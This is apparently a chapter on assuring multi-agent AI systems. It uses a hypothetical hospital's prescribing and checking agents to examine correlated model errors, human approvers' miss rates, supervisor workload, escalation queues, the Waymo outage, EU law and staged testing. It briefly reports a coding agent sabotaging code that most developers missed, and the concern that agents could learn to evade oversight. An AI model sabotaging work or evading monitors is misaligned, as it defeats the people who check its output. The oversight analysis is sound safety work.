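Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. In N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions do fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote a missile-launch decision program from one specification without communicating. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

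Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language, and 48 programs passed the initial tests. Of a million inputs, 429 caused at least two programs to fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle that encloses three points but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

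Majority voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because one program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the single-program average. Voting corrects one program's mistake only if the other two programs are right, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

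Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across twelve models and 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

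### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors. It analyzes 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from another. It also analyzes 20 models' ratings of how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 résumé-job pairs.

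When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed about 13% and 33% of the time. On the first leaderboard, sharing a provider added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. More accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different providers. Replacing both of the hospital's models with better ones could therefore reduce the number of errors but increase the share of errors that both models make.

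This measure shows how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. It matters most if the checking agent calculates a dose itself and compares it with the draft, because the comparison misses an error when both doses are wrong and identical. Kim, Garg and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

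Studies from 2026 have mostly confirmed that models share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. The paper estimates how many independent judges would be worth as much as a panel of n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 count as about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would count as only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of model and prompt, and *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports about 2.9 from 17 models that interpret images.

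A panel may still be better than its members, as it was in *SynthAVE*. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the correct answer was often outvoted. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

When a system has three or more checkers, average correlation also doesn't determine how many harmful drafts get past all of them. Suppose three checkers each miss 10 of 100 harmful drafts, and each pair has two misses in common. If those are the same two drafts for every pair, two drafts get past all three checkers, but if they are different drafts for each pair, none do. The correlations between pairs are the same in both cases.

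*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures its effect on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no voting rule could have produced the right answer on those problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate is uncertain, but even the lower end of its 95% interval (3.0% to 8.1%) is above the prediction.

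The evidence on choosing different providers is less consistent. In both *SynthAVE* and *Hidden Clones*, errors were more correlated within a family of models than between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference between the two in numerical estimates. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, while eight other models averaged 0.90 with one another even though they were developed independently. The hospital bought its two agents from different vendors, but that alone is weak evidence that they make different mistakes. To find out, it would need to test that pair on drug doses.

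### When more agents help

How agents are connected also affects what happens to a mistake. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four arrangements of several agents. The study covered 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every arrangement had the same tools and total computing budget.

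| Architecture | How the agents work | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does the whole task | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately, and their outputs are joined without comparison | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents discuss their answers with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator directs the agents, which also talk to one another | 5.1 | 45.2% |
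| Centralised | A coordinator assigns the work and checks the results | 4.4 | 46.3% |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the record of each run, how much extra work coordination failures caused. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks, compared with 53% for the single agent, so the figure doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues accounted for other features of the systems, error amplification by itself didn't significantly predict success.

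The type of task mattered more. On financial analysis, where agents could research company filings and news in parallel, centralised agents succeeded 63% of the time and a single agent 35%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the previous one, all the multi-agent arrangements did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. They also did slightly worse on software engineering. On office tasks, results ranged from 11% worse to 6% better. Extra agents tended to reduce performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, though that threshold comes from models released in 2025 or earlier and may differ for newer ones.

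These results are only indirect evidence about the hospital's checking agent. The total budget was fixed, so adding agents left less computing for each one, whereas the hospital can add a checker without reducing the ordering agent's computing. Also, nobody compared the independent agents' work, so their poor results are weak evidence about redundant checkers whose answers are compared.

A central coordinator helps only if it catches mistakes instead of passing them on. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), errors spread quickly through systems with a central hub and more slowly through decentralised ones. The hospital's patient record is such a hub because both agents and the doctor read it. One wrong entry can mislead all of them.

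### The case for an imperfect checker

A checker can still be useful without being nearly perfect. Radpour (2026) argues this in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, a response to LabSafety Bench, which tests whether AI models can identify laboratory hazards. The test's developers concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy in laboratories, partly because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour objects that this treats the model as if it worked alone. People miss hazards when they are tired or have grown used to a danger, and a model doesn't fail for those reasons.

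In Radpour's example, a researcher identifies 80% of hazards and an AI assistant identifies 70%. Multiplying the miss rates of 20% and 30% gives 6%, so together they identify 94%. If the researcher is on a night shift and identifies only 50% of hazards, adding the assistant raises the total from 50% to 85%.

Some evidence suggests that people and models make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The people's errors correlated at 0.41 with the models' errors, while the two main models' errors correlated at 0.60 with each other. So a person may add more to an AI checker than a second AI would.

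But a correlation of 0.41 is still far from independence. Claude Sonnet, one of the models, and groups of three people were both wrong on 22% of the items, whereas the figure would have been 13% if their errors had been independent. If the same correlation applied to Radpour's researcher and assistant, they would both miss about 13.5% of hazards instead of 6%. The assistant would add 6.5 percentage points to the researcher's 80%, less than half the 14 points Radpour calculates.

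Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer uncritically to the AI, and considers this the most dangerous situation. He argues that errors remain largely uncorrelated if the AI only advises or audits. Shi and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this when the AI advises. Without assistance, the groups were right on 37% of the items that Sonnet got wrong. When people first saw three possible answers from Sonnet, that share fell to 21%, although overall accuracy barely changed. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop.

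An audit might work better after the person's decision. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether it helps to record people's judgement before showing them advice. In the hospital, the doctor could review each draft first, and the checking agent could then screen only the approved ones. A missing flag could not then influence the doctor's decision on that draft, though the doctor might still rely on the later check. This order would also take more of the doctor's time.

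Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor inconvenience compared with missed hazards. In the kidney case, though, the vendor had made the checking agent accept earlier approvals to reduce false alarms. False alarms can have serious consequences if people respond by weakening the check.

The hospital's checking agent is worth having only if the doctor and agent together miss fewer than the 10% of harmful drafts that a doctor misses alone. Their combined miss rate is the agent's miss rate multiplied by the doctor's miss rate on harmful drafts the agent didn't flag. If the doctor misses half of those drafts, the agent has to miss fewer than 20% of harmful drafts, and an agent that misses 40% is worse than having no agent. An agent that misses 5% is an improvement even if its errors overlap with the doctor's. Radpour is therefore right that a fixed accuracy threshold is a poor test, but the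 hospital can't find the right threshold without measuring how the doctor behaves when the agent is there.

### What a standard should require

A standard should not treat checks as independent by default. Until the hospital has evidence, it should assume that the doctor catches nothing the checking agent misses. If the agent misses 5% of harmful orders, the hospital would then claim that one gets through each day, instead of 0.1. It can claim a lower figure once it has measured how many of the agent's misses the doctor catches. Some developers will consider this default too strict, since even overlapping checks usually catch something extra, but a developer who expects the checks to work well together should be willing to test them.

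The most important evidence is a **measured joint failure rate**. The hospital could have the agent and the doctor separately screen the same 1,000 harmful drafts in a test system. Suppose the agent misses 50 and the doctor misses 100. Nogueira and colleagues explain that if the errors are independent, the expected number of shared misses is the product of the two counts divided by the number of tests, or 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5. If there are actually 25, the agent and the doctor miss the same drafts five times as often as independence predicts, and about 0.5 harmful orders a day would get through. The hospital should then repeat the test with the doctor seeing the agent's flags as usual, and use that result in its safety case. With three or more checkers, it should count the drafts that all of them miss, because that number can't be calculated from the rates for pairs.

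People's miss rates need measuring too, since an assumed rate can be far too optimistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught only 44% of planted errors. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that planted errors measure only how well people detect the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. The hospital should therefore add real mistakes to the test set as it discovers them.

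A standard should also ask for evidence that the checkers differ in more than their vendors. The hospital should list what the checkers share, including models, data sources, settings and instructions, and show that they make different mistakes on its own drafts. For the kidney hazard, a simple date check may add more protection than another language model. Shared instructions can also cause shared failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that every coding agent received. If the hospital never defines "approved", a checker from a third vendor could misunderstand it in the same way.

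Joint testing can be expensive, but vendors could make it cheaper by sharing with customers the test cases their agents missed. The hospital could mix these into a doctor's ordinary list in the test system. Each case would help measure how often the doctor misses what the agent missed, which separate testing does not measure.

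## Assuring the work of the people in the system

The hospital needs to know how often its doctor misses a harmful draft. That rate depends on the doctor's skill, how many drafts are waiting, what the screen shows and what the doctor thinks the checking agent has already done. Evidence about a person therefore has a scope and assumptions, just like evidence about a brake or an AI agent. If a doctor misses 10% of harmful drafts in a morning test with 40 drafts, that is weak evidence of the miss rate on a night shift with 140 drafts.

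The assessor is judging the job rather than the individual doing it. If a competent doctor can't do the job reliably with the planned screen and workload, the hospital should usually change the screen or the workload.

### Four roles

An assurance case that only mentions a "human in the loop" leaves out what the person does. The person may have any of four roles, and each needs different evidence.

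| Role | What the person does | Hospital example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Decides whether a particular action may go ahead | The doctor who signs a draft | How many harmful drafts they reject, and how many good ones, at a normal workload |
| Supervisor | Watches agents at work and steps in | A pharmacist who monitors the agents on several wards | How soon they notice a problem and whether stepping in fixes it, with the planned number of agents |
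| Teammate | Does part of the work | A doctor who plans a complicated treatment with the ordering agent | How the pair performs compared with each alone, for each part of the task |
| Fallback | Takes over when the agents fail | Ward staff who prescribe on paper when the system is down | Drills that measure how long the takeover takes and how well people then work without the agents |

Evidence that a person does one role well may not show that they can do another. After two years of signing drafts, a doctor may reliably catch wrong doses on a screen but be slow to write a prescription from scratch. The assessor should also look for events that put the same person in two roles at once. For example, if the checking agent fails on a busy afternoon, the doctor has to take over its checks while the list of drafts to sign keeps growing.

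### Do people and AI do better together?

Most studies compare a person who uses AI with a person who doesn't. The hospital's agents will draft and screen prescriptions whether or not a person approves them, so the hospital also needs to know whether the approver improves on the AI's results.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which used older, non-generative AI. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

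Combining a person with an AI improved performance when the person alone was better than the AI (g = 0.46) and reduced it when the AI alone was better (g = −0.54). One study in the collection found both effects with the same interface and equally accurate AI.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

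Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the hospital's doctor does. Combinations of people and AI performed worse than the better of the two alone on decision tasks (g = −0.27). They seemed to perform better on tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19), although that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

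The AI in those experiments is now old, but newer studies show much the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier collection. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also covered AI alone, people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35).

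Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different subtasks. This may be the most useful finding for someone designing a mixed system, but it is only an association, since nobody randomly assigned the experiments to one arrangement or the other. AI agents also did most of the searching, reading and data extraction for *AutoAnalysis*. People audited 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a sanity check.

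These averages come from very different tasks, so the hospital can't use them to predict its own results. But it can make the same comparison by giving identical drafts to the doctor alone, the agents alone, and the doctor working with the agents. If it doesn't test the agents alone, it could mistake the checking agent's contribution for the doctor's.

### Working with an agent as a teammate

An agent can also change how its teammate works. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could do almost everything a human partner could, including writing text, choosing images and sending messages. Ju and Aral then tested the teams' 11,024 ads on the social network X, where the ads appeared about five million times.

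People with an AI partner each produced 50% more ads than people with a human partner. Their text was better, but teams of two people produced better images. The ads from human-AI teams were also more alike. On X, ads from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. This is a good reason for assessors to test each part of a task separately, because an overall score could have concealed the weaker images.

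People who wrote advertisements with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, delegated 17% more of the work and spent more of their time giving instructions. If a doctor's work changes in the same way, a miss rate measured before the doctor started using the agent is out of date, because noticing a wrong dose in someone else's draft is a different task from choosing the dose. However, doctors may edit more, because prescribing a drug is much more serious than writing an advertisement.

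More involvement by the person doesn't always help. *HAS-Bench (2026)* tests agents with simulated people, and 13 tasks that succeeded at one level of human involvement failed at a higher level. The causes included simulated people stepping in too early and giving redundant or distracting input. Real people may behave differently, but a trial should record the harm that interventions cause as well as the harm they prevent.

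### What approvers look at

Most of the recent evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions comes from software developers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. These agents may stop to ask permission to run a command or read a file. Some of these actions leave no trace in the finished code, so a developer who reads only the code can't check them afterwards.

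Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Similarly, a doctor at the hospital who reads every draft carefully might click "yes" without thinking when the ordering agent asks to fetch records from another clinic. The assessor should therefore list each type of approval and collect evidence for each.

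Two other results from the survey affect how a hospital should collect that evidence. Autonomy varied more from one developer to another than from one activity to another, so testing a single doctor isn't enough. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents also approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Perhaps heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Whatever the reason, a record that staff attended a course on the risks is poor evidence that they check requests carefully. The survey relies on self-reports, and Wu and colleagues did not try to recruit a representative sample.

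People can also miss problems when they do look. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Researchers who studied people controlling several robots devised a simple formula for the number of agents one supervisor can handle, called the fan-out:

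fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

An agent's neglect time is how long it can work acceptably without attention, and its interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to deal with it each time. Suppose each ward has its own ordering agent, which runs for 36 minutes before it needs a doctor for 4 minutes. While one agent runs, the doctor can deal with nine others, so the fan-out, the number of agents one doctor can supervise, is 36/4 + 1 = 10.

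Ten is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that the agents never need help at the same time. If both times vary randomly, with exponential distributions, each request waits about 8 minutes on average and the supervisor handles 12.5 requests an hour instead of 15. Interaction time also tends to rise as agents are added, because the supervisor has to remember what each one was doing.

More seriously, the formula assumes that agents need attention only when they request it. No agent requested help in the kidney case. A restocking agent that keeps a drug scarce without alerting anyone would appear to have a long neglect time.

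Long and colleagues tested real supervisors, but only 16 of them, and for only 20 minutes on each of two coding projects. The developers did one project with their ordinary tools and the other with ParallelPilot, which helps people plan the work and shows what each agent is doing.

| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents used at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
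| Noticed when an agent finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting an agent (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The supervisors could run more agents and knew better when to step in, but there was no clear evidence that stepping in worked any better. The participants also didn't have to review the code. The hospital equivalent would be supervising prescriptions without checking any doses. A vendor that advertises how many agents one person can run should also provide evidence that the person can correct them.

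Supervision starts earlier than these measures suggest. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* describes developers who begin overseeing an agent while configuring it and planning its work. An assessor who watches only the dashboard would miss this early supervision, including any limits the pharmacist sets before a shift.

### A queue for the doctor

A ward agent that stops and waits for the doctor makes no new requests in the meantime. But patients keep arriving however long the doctor's list is, so the hospital needs a different calculation for escalations, the drafts that require close review.

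Suppose one doctor handles all the escalations and can resolve 15 an hour, or one every 4 minutes on average. The usual simple model assumes that escalations arrive at random and independently of one another, that the time each one takes follows an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few long ones), and that the doctor takes them in order. If a escalations arrive per hour and the doctor can resolve s, the average wait in hours before the doctor starts on one is

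a / (s × (s − a))

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the doctor is busy | Average wait | Chance of waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 8 min | 5% |
| 12 | 80% | 16 min | 18% |
| 13 | 87% | 26 min | 32% |
| 14 | 93% | 56 min | 57% |

If the doctor can resolve 15 escalations an hour, an increase from 12 to 14 an hour more than triples the wait, and at 15 an hour the list grows without limit. A manager who sees only 14 an hour coming in might reasonably think the doctor has some capacity to spare.

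The figures are long-run averages. At 14 escalations an hour, a list that starts empty would take days to reach an average wait of 56 minutes, so waits would be shorter if the doctor cleared the list every evening. They would be half as long if every escalation took exactly 4 minutes, and longer if a few took much more time than the model assumes.

The model also shows why the doctor has a strong incentive to hurry when the list is long. At 14 arrivals an hour, cutting the average review from 4 minutes to 3 reduces the wait from 56 minutes to 7. Everyone would notice the shorter wait, but not the harmful drafts the doctor missed by hurrying, unless the hospital measured them. The hospital should therefore test the doctor's miss rate with a realistic list, not unlimited time.

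A second doctor sharing the list would cut the wait to about one minute without either doctor hurrying. Taking urgent cases first would cost less than adding a doctor. If 2 of the 14 escalations each hour are urgent, those wait about 4 minutes and the others about 65. But this works only if someone or something identifies the urgent cases correctly, and that claim also needs evidence.

### The San Francisco power outage

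The model's least realistic assumption may be that requests arrive independently. Reid and colleagues are concerned that oversight in multi-agent systems can saturate faster than people can intervene. Something similar happened on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had cars all over the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and the backlog delayed some responses. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that cars stopped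 at intersections with their hazard lights on and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service and resumed it a day later.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and the requests had worked in smaller outages. Each request was still as safe as before, but the fleet had grown, and one event now caused many cars to send requests at the same time.

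The fan-out formula gives a rough estimate of the remote workers' spare capacity. Waymo's *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* reports about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about 43 cars per worker. If every car is on the road and each request takes one minute, the workers are fully occupied when each car asks for help once every 43 minutes on average. In a city where many traffic lights have lost power, a car could reach several of them in that time. The real margin is wider, because not every car is driving at once and many won't need to ask for help.

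Nobody outside Waymo can calculate the margin properly, because the company's account of the outage doesn't include the number of requests or the length of the delays. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote workers, and none disclosed how often those workers intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). An assessor needs that rate for both an ordinary day and the worst day the system is supposed to handle.

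Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that companies should have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. She described remote workers as people who are there when the system doesn't respond as it should, which makes them a fallback. They were also acting as approvers for the cars, so the same event increased the demand for both roles.

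Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This relieves the remote workers but transfers the decision to the software, so Waymo now needs evidence that the software decides well without human confirmation.

The hospital's own safety rules could cause a similar surge. Under the conditional guarantees described earlier, a renewal goes to the doctor for closer review when a new test result arrives. Suppose the laboratory's computer fails and then releases all the delayed results together. Escalations rise from 12 to 36 an hour for one hour, and the doctor falls behind by 21. When arrivals return to 12 an hour, the doctor can work through only three of the extra cases each hour, so clearing them takes seven hours.

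### What European law and aviation guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
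- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene in the system or stop it safely.

For certain uses of remote biometric identification, the EU AI Act requires two qualified people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. It also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

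Article 14's list is sensible, but it mostly describes what people must be able to do. A provider could supply a clear explanation and a stop button without anyone measuring how often a tired doctor uses them correctly. The article doesn't specify a detection rate or a maximum waiting time, so a standard would have to add them.

Every item on the list gets harder when agents delegate to other agents. Suppose the doctor asks the ordering agent for a treatment plan, and it asks three other agents to check allergies, find current guidelines and reserve the drugs. The doctor sees one plan, but to understand its limits, the doctor would need to know the limits of all four agents, which may come from different vendors. Stopping the ordering agent might not stop the others, and overriding the plan wouldn't cancel the reservation. If each of the three agents delegated to three more, the doctor would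 be signing off on the work of 13 agents.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that the Act does not define agents and regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. The European standard that is supposed to turn Article 14 into detailed requirements was still a working draft in early 2026. They argue that any such standard must address the gap that arises when a system carries out many steps without approval for each one. They also suggest that reinforcement learning could lead agents to evade oversight. They advise starting with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The hospital already has most of this from its hazard analysis, but needs to add who can stop or reverse each action, and how quickly.

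The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) deals with changing roles more directly. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes three levels: assistance to people, human-AI teaming, and advanced automation. Teaming has two forms. In cooperation, the AI helps a person achieve that person's own goal, the division of tasks is fixed in advance, and the two don't need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the person and the AI work towards a shared goal and can change strategy and reassign tasks as they go, so they need a shared understanding and good communication.

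EASA's distinction between cooperation and collaboration would help the hospital. An ordering agent is cooperating if it always drafts the orders and the doctor always approves them. If the agent can suggest a different treatment and take over part of the monitoring, it is collaborating, and the hospital needs evidence that the doctor always knows who is doing what. But EASA's paper is guidance for aviation, and its definitions describe a person and an AI-based system. They don't settle how a doctor should share an understanding with three agents that may disagree with one another.

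### Whether to keep the doctor's approval

The hospital has good reasons not to rely on the doctor's signature. For decisions that AI makes better than people do, adding a person has tended to make the result worse. Approvers often don't look closely, and a long list gives them less time to check each draft. Waiting for approval can also harm a patient who needs a drug urgently. And a team that counts the signature as protection may never build a better safeguard, such as the simple date check for the kidney hazard, which works at any hour and with any number of drafts waiting.

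The hospital still has good reasons to keep the doctor. Shi and colleagues found that people and models make partly different mistakes, so even a fairly inaccurate doctor may catch something the agents miss. The doctor may also know things that aren't in the record, for instance that a patient has just mentioned taking a relative's tablets. And the experiments mostly measure average performance. An agent could be better than doctors on average but much worse on a rare condition its vendor never tested, which is where the hospital most needs someone to notice its mistakes.

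Approval also gives some protection against attacks. If an attacker manipulates an agent, the doctor can still reject its draft, provided that the agent can't write to the approval field and the doctor sees enough of the record to recognise a bad draft.

Doctors should probably still approve new prescriptions and renewals with new test results, where they have something to judge, but no longer be asked to sign drafts they don't consider. If the law allows it, routine renewals that pass every automatic check could go to a pharmacist who reviews a random sample. Doctors would then have more time for each remaining draft. Until tests show how much a doctor's signature adds to safety, the safety case should still assume that it adds nothing.

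The hospital also has to decide what happens when nobody answers in time. Waymo's cars waited, which is often safe for one car but blocked streets when many did it together. Delaying a sleeping tablet by an hour rarely does harm, but the same delay can be dangerous with an antibiotic for sepsis, so the software should call a second doctor well before then. The time limit should depend on the drug, and the hospital should test it on a night when the list is already long.

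## Testing the assembled system

To test whether its time limits hold on a busy night, the hospital needs both agents, the doctor, the nurse and the stock list working together. But it should start with smaller tests, where simple faults are easier to find. If a patient in a test of the whole system got the wrong dose, nobody could easily tell whether the cause was a misread record, a misunderstood message or a doctor in a hurry. The testing therefore goes in five stages, from single agents to limited use with patients.

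| Stage | What to measure | What permits moving on | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Single agents | How consistently each agent does what its capability envelope lists, including with bad inputs | Every listed ability meets its target over repeated trials, and outside controls block every forbidden action | How others will interpret the agent's output |
| 2. Pairs | What each participant relies on when it receives something from the other | No unacceptable outcome on any link, in either direction | Problems that need a third participant |
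| 3. Whole system in simulation | Harmful outcomes per run, how far a mistake spreads and who catches it | Every configuration the hospital plans to use meets the failure-rate target | What real staff will do |
| 4. Whole system with real people | Harmful and good drafts that staff reject, waiting times and workarounds | Staff meet the targets at the planned workload and on the worst shift | Rare failures, and habits that take months to form |
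| 5. Limited operation | Near misses, corrections and effects on patients | Results match the predictions for a set period before each expansion | Behaviour at full scale |

The hospital should set the targets before it sees any results, because after months of work it is tempting to accept a disappointing figure. If a test leads a vendor to change an agent, that agent goes back to the first stage.

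### Single agents and pairs

Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's capability (whether it can succeed) from its reliability (whether it succeeds consistently over repeated trials). On a hospital ward, reliability matters more. If an ordering agent reads each kidney result correctly 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 90% chance of reading ten in a row correctly.

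The tester should therefore repeat cases as well as add new ones. Suppose the agent misreads 5 records out of 500. If it misreads the same 5 every time, the hospital can look for what they have in common, such as a scanned page, and keep such records away from the agent. If it misreads different ones each time, the hospital needs another safeguard. The single-agent tests should also include an empty field, two laboratory results that contradict each other, and a server too slow to finish a check. When the server is too slow, the draft should reach the doctor marked "unscreened".

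In the second stage, the tester takes each link in the inventory and runs its two participants together. This stage also includes tests against reference agents. To test whether the ordering agent's notes influence the checking agent, the tester can submit 100 unsafe drafts without notes and then the same 100 with the note "dose confirmed". If the checking agent misses 5 the first time and 30 the second, it is treating the note as evidence.

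Pair tests also have to run long enough, and some should start after something has already gone wrong. The ordering and restocking agents would work together indefinitely if every delivery were full. A tester who starts with 100 doses on the shelf and simulates eight weeks will find that the stock never gets back to 125, which exposes the drug shortage described earlier. No pair test will fully reproduce the kidney case, because that case involves both agents and the doctor.

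### Counting configurations and runs

The assembled system can have more than one configuration. Suppose the hospital may have to use any of four versions of the ordering agent, three of the checking agent and five of the restocking agent, and any of six staffing patterns (weekday, evening, night, weekend, holiday and emergency cover). That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 360 configurations.

Each one needs many runs, where a run is one prescription followed from the draft to the dose. If a configuration fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is

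(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system's failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs is about 5%. So 3,000 runs without a failure support a claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free runs gives this upper limit approximately. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total to support the same claim.

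| What the tests cover | Configurations | Runs at 3,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 360 | 1,080,000 |
| Every combination of three choices | At least 120 | At least 360,000 |
| Every pair of choices | At least 30 | At least 90,000 |
| One fixed version of each agent, all six staffing patterns | 6 | 18,000 |

Covering every pair means testing each version of each agent at least once with each version of every other agent and with each staffing pattern. This takes at least 30 configurations, because the five versions of the restocking agent and the six staffing patterns make 30 pairs, and each configuration contains only one of them. Here, 30 are enough if the tester arranges the other agents' versions carefully.

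At an assumed 50 cents of computing per run, testing every pair would cost $45,000 and testing every configuration $540,000. Pairwise testing is cheaper, but its 30 configurations cover at most 120 of the 342 possible combinations of three choices, or about a third, because each configuration contains only four. The kidney hazard might depend on the version of the ordering agent, the version of the checking agent and how busy the doctor is on that shift. Those three choices make 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 combinations, of which the pairwise tests cover at most 30.

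The hazard analysis can fill much of this gap, because it identifies which choices matter in combination. The hospital could test all 72 combinations for the kidney hazard in 216,000 runs, rotating the restocking versions among them. Reducing the number of configurations would be better still. If the vendors agree to one version each, six configurations remain, and the hospital can test them all in 18,000 runs.

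Even with the 95% confidence level, a configuration that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 5% chance of passing, which means completing 3,000 runs without a failure. If all 30 configurations were that bad, one or two would probably pass, and out of 360 about 18 would. Repeating a failed trial of the same system until it passes raises this chance to about 40% over ten attempts. The hospital should decide on the number of attempts beforehand and restart the count after every change to the system.

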